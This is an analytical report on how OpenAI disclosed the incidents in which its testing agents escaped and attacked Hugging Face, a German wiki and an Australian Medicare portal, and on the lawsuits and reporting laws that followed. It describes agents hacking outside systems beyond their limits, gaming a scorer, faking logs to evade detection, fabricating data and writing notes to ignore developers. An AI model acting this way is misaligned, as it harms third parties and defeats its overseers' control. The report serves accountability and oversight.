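OpenAI came forward only after its victim did, but this is a fairly weak criticism because the company apparently did not know it was responsible until 20 July. Its security alert on 19 July had no known connection to Hugging Face's announcement. The stolen credentials would probably have led the investigation that followed to Hugging Face even without the announcement. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would then have told the public.

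OpenAI's failure to disclose the early July takeover sooner is harder to excuse. Its staff had investigated the takeover two weeks before the first statement, so the company did not need to wait for the new inquiry. Readers needed to know about the takeover to judge whether the escape was a one-off and whether OpenAI had been careless to resume testing. OpenAI left it out on 21 July and 28 July, and disclosed it on 5 August.

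Both July accounts were therefore incomplete. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive, and the people writing the statements may not have connected the two events at first. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI is not known to have repeated a statement after learning it was false. It also corrected the largest omission itself within 15 days.

Outside pressure may have helped prompt OpenAI's update of 28 July, which followed the Reuters story, Hugging Face's timeline and public demands for more detail. But the company had already promised to share its findings, so it might have published the same facts on the same dates anyway.

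### Gaps in the technical report

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's 37-page report less technical than Hugging Face's shorter one, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report also left out the prompt, the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about the omission.

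The prompt would help show how far the agents departed from their instructions. OpenAI had said in July that models in the test are asked to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". An agent that attacks a third party's servers after being told to stay inside the test is more worrying than one told vaguely to succeed by any means.

Forlini also noted that the report contained none of the messages the agents had left for one another. The accompanying blog post quoted several, including some in which agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but OpenAI had chosen the excerpts.

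### What the outside researchers could check

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

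The researchers also challenged OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would detect their cheating. The attack was therefore partly an attempt to avoid detection, which is more troubling than a search for solutions.

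The researchers were independent in some respects. They took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their experiments. When they complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They praised the company as very forthcoming.

But OpenAI also set important limits:

- It defined the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The warning signs in May and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems were outside the scope.
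- It could redact any non-public information. The researchers said that, except where their report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- It allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, citing intellectual property.

The researchers also acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to be gentle when access depends on the company's goodwill.

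The main limitation of the outside review for judging OpenAI's disclosure is that it examined only the agents, whereas Quinn Emanuel had examined what Cruise's employees knew and when. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the researchers did not assess OpenAI's own investigation and had not seen its technical report before publication. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings, but it was working to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The dates on which OpenAI's employees noticed the warning signs therefore come mostly from the company's own account.

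### Demands for the logs

The first calls for more information came from within the industry. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 24 July, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to a rival, were asking for a fuller account. Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

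On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Twenty-nine House members asked OpenAI on 10 August to release its logs and answer 23 questions, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026).

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It said it was building systems that could shut models down automatically, but it did not provide the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Greg Casar, the Democrat who led the request, called the reply "insufficient". Casar (2026) listed questions he considered unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests,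 and whether the company had told any government agency about the intrusion.

OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some of the logs, because they presumably contain working attack methods and other companies' credentials. That reason doesn't apply to a count of earlier escapes or a list of the agencies it had informed.

On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside review and asked about messages its agents had reportedly left on public websites. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, was investigating the company's handling of the breach. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI, and California later sued the company.

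### Paused training and the delay to Astra

The clearest commercial effect on OpenAI was delay. It paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later account of Astra's development. It also shut down the research model that had led the attack.

Astra came out on 3 September, several weeks late. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time on safety. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had classified Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that the company's own policy required a pause at that level. Astra might therefore have been late even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

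OpenAI would have had to secure its systems and retrain its models even if it had told the public everything on 21 July, so this work was not a penalty for poor disclosure. The way it disclosed the incident more plausibly explains the demands for logs, the arguments over the outside review and some of the congressional letters. These took up the company's time and lost it goodwill, but none was a fine or an order to stop operating.

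Some of OpenAI's trouble came from disclosing more. The video of the Black Hat talk spread quickly, and many viewers found the details more unsettling than they had expected, according to Forlini (2026). Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the warning signs, and The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that his evidence came from OpenAI's own report. Hawley would have had a weaker case if the company had left out the May sighting and the June alert.

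In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's admission may have made theirs less embarrassing, or they may have expected questions and wanted to disclose the incidents before being asked.

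## OpenAI's undisclosed incidents, the Medicare portal and California's lawsuit

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after admitting responsibility. Two other incidents became public only because someone else revealed them. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had filled an abandoned German website with thousands of posts. Australia's prime minister announced at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, which had known about both incidents for weeks, then apologised to Australia and drew up rules for disclosing such cases. In November 2026 California sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and frustrating the state's investigation.

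### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents discovered it. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts on the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports about 18,000. Somebody had deleted the pages, but four researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) rebuilt them from the site's edit history. The Nightingale Collective, which led the research, published the findings on 4 September 2026.

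OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not told the public. According to The Next Web, Reuters had reported that the company's leaders learned of the posts weeks earlier and kept them hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, but that does not address whether leaders kept the posts hidden.

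"Weeks" is vague, but if leaders had known about the wiki for even two weeks, they knew when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. That report was about a different event, so leaving out the wiki did not make it false, and the posts did little harm because almost nobody used the site. But people were reading the report to judge how well OpenAI controlled its agents, and the posts were relevant because they showed another large group of those agents writing to the public internet.

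### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident was more serious. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another government agency, Services Australia. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

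The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November after a senator requested them.

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented the breach but not told Australia |
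| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in a Services Australia inbox |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia checked the report before word reached the prime minister's office |
| 19 to 23 September | 4 days | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

OpenAI accounts for the first 83 days of the delay and the Australian government for the last 13. OpenAI's security team found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it by 12 August. The size of that review might explain why the team needed weeks to find the breach. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to take another month to report it, because Services Australia needed the information to protect its server.

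According to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface without an account or password. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during that month. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email.

According to OpenAI's own findings, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or set up lasting access.

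OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Uber had passed off a break-in as a reported security flaw, but OpenAI admitted that its model had broken in and explained what the model had read. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The wording was therefore fairly candid, but a public tip line was an odd place to report an AI agent's break-in to a government server.

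Services Australia caused some of the later delay. Its staff found the email on a Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and began testing the reported flaw on Monday. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The messages show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready. The government therefore chose at least part of the final wait, and OpenAI is not solely to blame for the public not learning of the breach until 23 September.

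OpenAI replied to House members on 31 August, at least 19 days after its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. Greg Casar said the reply did not answer how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission.

### A research finding or a security incident

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki posts because it treated them as an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already described in its research. It said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident, with a victim to inform. According to OpenAI, neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. In a post on X quoted by Gizmodo, it said it was "past time for us to define standards".

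This distinction has some merit. AI researchers routinely provoke and record misbehaviour, and public notices for every case would be too numerous to read. But research papers usually describe a model's tendencies, while the wiki posts were actions OpenAI's agents had taken on someone else's website.

The Next Web also points out that OpenAI had signed a standard of sorts, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly fit either category, so OpenAI was right that a gap existed, even if it exaggerated its size.

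In the Medicare portal case, the lack of a standard for misalignment can't explain why OpenAI's security team waited a month to email the server's owner. Breaking into a government server is a security incident by any ordinary definition, and the security team was the one that recorded it.

### The apology

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, six days after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach. The apology covered both the breach and the company's response to it, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese said the company had been constructive and open with the government since the news came out.

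A week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. "That should not have happened," he said of the models' access to government websites. "We also should have handled our response better." *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes him, also reports that OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site. Kwon also described new internal measures against rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend, and *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) suggests that this spared the company some attention.

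OpenAI also sent notices to about 100 third parties. No regulator had fined it by then, so publicity, the parliamentary inquiry and the risk of future penalties were the main pressures on it. Australia's government was preparing AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach had strengthened the case for it.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, between the wiki report and the Medicare announcement, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

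- OpenAI will publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days.
- It will publish a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation will take longer. OpenAI expects to use this track mainly for complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it can hold back details for security or legal reasons. It says it will lean towards openness when it isn't sure how much an incident matters.

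The tight deadlines suit cases that stay inside the company. The wiki and the Medicare portal both belonged to third parties, so OpenAI could have put both incidents on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline. There are good reasons to give a victim time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it, but they do not justify delay in telling the victim. A framework for public disclosure does little to prevent that delay.

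An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but is overruled, can take it to senior leadership. If Reuters was right about the wiki, that disclosure had stalled with senior leadership. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI would face no set penalty for missing its own deadlines, though its public promise gives outsiders a standard to judge it by. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation.

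OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model looked for leaked access keys on GitHub, failed to get the earnings data it needed, and made up the figures. In a third case, agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could fetch it.

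OpenAI said it had observed all this behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before the report. OpenAI may have noticed it long after it happened. A deadline that starts when an employee flags a case can't shorten the delay in noticing incidents. That delay also accounted for up to 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case.

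### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. No court has tested the allegations in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state's main accusation of deception is about OpenAI's statements on testing. According to the complaint, the company told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, broke its own policies and carried on testing. It also says that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

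OpenAI's own technical report supports part of this. It describes how staff traced a security alert to the agents in June and let the test continue, which helps the state show that oversight failed. To prove deception, the state must also show that the earlier assurances were misleading, and a company can honestly describe a monitoring system that later misses something. In the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds, the only claims that survived the judge's ruling concerned security assurances made before the hack. Much of California's case also concerns assurances made before the incident.

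The complaint also gives a new number: OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the office's press release instead uses "at least 80". The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control. Uploading a spreadsheet to a public website and breaking into a government server could each count as one event. Even so, the number suggests that agents got out of control regularly, which no one could have learned from the account of a single attack.

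Some of the complaint's wording goes further than the known facts. It refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", apparently meaning the Medicare portal, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. According to the complaint, OpenAI also claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published account, the company made the link itself and then contacted Hugging Face.

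### The response to the subpoenas

Bonta's office sent OpenAI subpoenas before suing. It says the company responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, which described selected incidents only in general terms. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

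This part of the lawsuit most directly concerns incomplete disclosure to a regulator. If the allegation is accurate, the state knew there had been more than 80 events but could not examine most of them. OpenAI may have had legal objections to some requests, and companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers. An open refusal is also very different from the conduct of Uber's security chief, who let the FTC believe that nothing had happened. Bonta's office knew that information was missing and could respond, in this case by suing.

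### The two claims and what they could cost

The complaint relies on two California statutes, but not on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, an order to stop the practices, and the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

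The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 80 events once, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two companies. That is less than a fifth of Cruise's fines for concealing one crash. But California courts have no single formula for counting violations, and they can count misleading statements or the people who received them. A million violations would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. To reach that count, the state would have to connect statements about research environments to a very large number of people, which is harder than for a product label.

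The other claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Governments have traditionally used it against problems such as pollution and blocked roads, and in California they have also used it against companies that sold lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI could reply that its agents have harmed a limited number of identifiable organisations, which can sue for themselves.

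If the state wins on this claim, a court can order abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the danger. For OpenAI, that might involve stricter isolation of its tests or closer monitoring, and it could matter much more than a modest penalty. Such an order would change how OpenAI runs its tests, but to improve disclosure, it would also have to require OpenAI to report incidents.

### OpenAI's reply

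An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had worked extensively to understand and address the problem since the Hugging Face attack, citing the technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework. OpenAI also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had found, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

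OpenAI has a point about being singled out, because Anthropic has described similar break-ins and California has not announced a similar lawsuit against Anthropic. But any unfairness would have no bearing on whether OpenAI's assurances were true or whether it answered the subpoenas properly. The measures OpenAI listed also came after the July attack, so they are better evidence of improvement than of what the company was doing when it gave the assurances.

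The filing of the complaint is the latest known step in the case. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was probably not yet due in early December.

Other states also acted. Fifteen states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web. On 14 October a group of attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That lawsuit concerns harm to users, not escaped agents.

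### The federal inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It had opened the inquiry during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, attributes this to a person familiar with the inquiry, who also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify. With both marketing materials and incident records, the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

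The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, as Uber's case showed, although news reports have mentioned possible civil penalties. A settlement might matter more, because a reporting condition like Uber's could require an AI company to disclose incidents for many years.

The demands also make it legally riskier to hide an incident. Sullivan's obstruction conviction depended on a pending FTC investigation, and OpenAI and Anthropic now face one. An employee who deliberately kept a relevant incident out of a company's answers could face the same charge.

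The White House has moved faster than the FTC. In October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government about incidents and fix them. Curi describes this as a response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

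The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that had helped study the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

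The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator could still share something that company policy forbids, and a company could enforce that policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing what information was involved and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches.

OpenAI's disclosure framework, then three weeks old, relies on staff to flag incidents and to object if their superiors decide against publishing. Whoever is right, employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator might hesitate to do either. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating clearly what its researchers may tell outsiders.

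### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. By 31 July it had announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One model got into a production database, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

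Anthropic therefore told the public about a week after starting its search, much faster than OpenAI did with the wiki or the Medicare portal. Anthropic had the advantage of searching one type of test, and OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity. But Anthropic had failed to notice the break-ins when they happened, and it looked for them because a competitor had admitted something similar. In South Korea, the scrutiny that followed SK Telecom's report seems to have led KT to delete its logs. OpenAI's admission had a better effect on Anthropic, though neither case involved a fine that could explain the difference.

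The July announcement was incomplete. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic revealed a fourth case of a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. There is no sign that the company knew about this case in July, but its first search evidently missed it.

In October Anthropic said that Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's everyday use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal tests. At the Australian hearing where Kwon apologised, Anthropic said that a review of its records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Like OpenAI's statement about patient records, this one relies on the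 company's own search.

Meta also said in the weeks after the July attack that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. Meta and Anthropic made their admissions after OpenAI did, and OpenAI made its own after Hugging Face's announcement, so none of the three can show that it would have come forward without outside prompting.

### Letting outsiders see the records

Companies can choose which incidents to describe, so OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to give outside evaluators closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators. They will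 publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already shown why such access matters. In October, its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

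METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report. The examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, such as security, but the omission gave readers of the public report too favorable a view of its monitoring.

Outside evaluators can correct that impression without publishing the secret material if the company shows them the relevant incidents. But OpenAI had limited the review of the Hugging Face attack to a period that began on 26 June, which excluded its agent's entry into the Medicare portal a week earlier.

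## What the laws on frontier AI require, and what a violation costs

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under two general statutes, although its law for frontier labs, SB 53, had been in effect since January. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official had said in August that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify as one. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a broader reporting duty and allows much larger fines.

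### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the law, however capable it is. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model responds.
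- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

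A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

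SB 53's injury requirement means that a company would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights unless someone was hurt.

### Was the July attack reportable?

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about three of the four categories. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that anyone took OpenAI's weights. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

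It is less clear whether the incident falls under the deception category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read the exclusion more narrowly in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The wording supports their reading, because the exclusion covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

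Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. But they were writing in July, and the evidence of deception has grown since. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, the outside researchers published their findings that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to avoid being caught cheating.

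Arnold and Llerena thought the remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI could argue that a break-in with little financial harm falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster, but the law requires only that the model's conduct demonstrate a greater risk. A joint attack on another company by hundreds of agents acting without supervision arguably does. The emergency office did not change its position. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

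The state's reading is defensible, but a company could not have been sure of it in July. Developers have to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe before they know whether they must report it. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report should help to answer those questions.

### What a report would have told the state

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

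OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained more than that, even though it was incomplete. If the attack had been reportable, the report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July. The state would therefore have learned little from it that the public did not already know. OpenAI had investigated the agents' earlier takeover of its software service between 5 and 7 July. If that takeover was reportable, a report was due by 22 July at the latest, two weeks before the public heard about it.

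SB 53 also says that a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but it doesn't have to. NHTSA requires carmakers to update their reports, and Cruise violated the agency's order by leaving the dragging out of its later crash reports.

The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office must produce an anonymised and aggregated annual summary. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are the only regular way the state might learn about unreleased models, but a company that makes no assessment has no summary to send.

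### Misleading statements

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still break the law. Unlike the prosecutors of Uber's security chief, California would not have to prove what a particular executive intended.

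This ban could cover more misleading accounts than the reporting duty, because it isn't limited to critical safety incidents. A company might break it by describing a minor escape in a way that misled people about its control over dangerous models. But the statement has to concern catastrophic risk or the framework, so a company that lied only about when it noticed a small breach might not be covered.

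### Employees who report their employer

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

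The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed eligibility with late amendments. An engineer on another team who found that someone had deleted incident logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

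The employee must also make the disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Journalists do not qualify, nor do outside evaluators such as METR, which was central to the dispute over the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

The narrow definition of an incident also weakens this protection. If the law did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, an employee who revealed that the company had kept quiet about it would not have been exposing a violation of the reporting requirement. To be protected, the employee would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that there was another violation or a catastrophic danger.

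### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition of a critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's. The Illinois definition does too, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Hugging Face attack would raise the same doubts in all three states.

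The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each type of incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
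|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
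| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Known fines by early December 2026 | None | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | None |

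The 72-hour reporting period in New York and Illinois starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal decision, as it can under the SEC's four-day rule. Both states also keep California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life.

Illinois has added independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted material. The audit covers the ban on misleading statements and the company's safety framework, including how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore discover an incident that a company had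 failed to report. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, includes a fine for skipping the audit.

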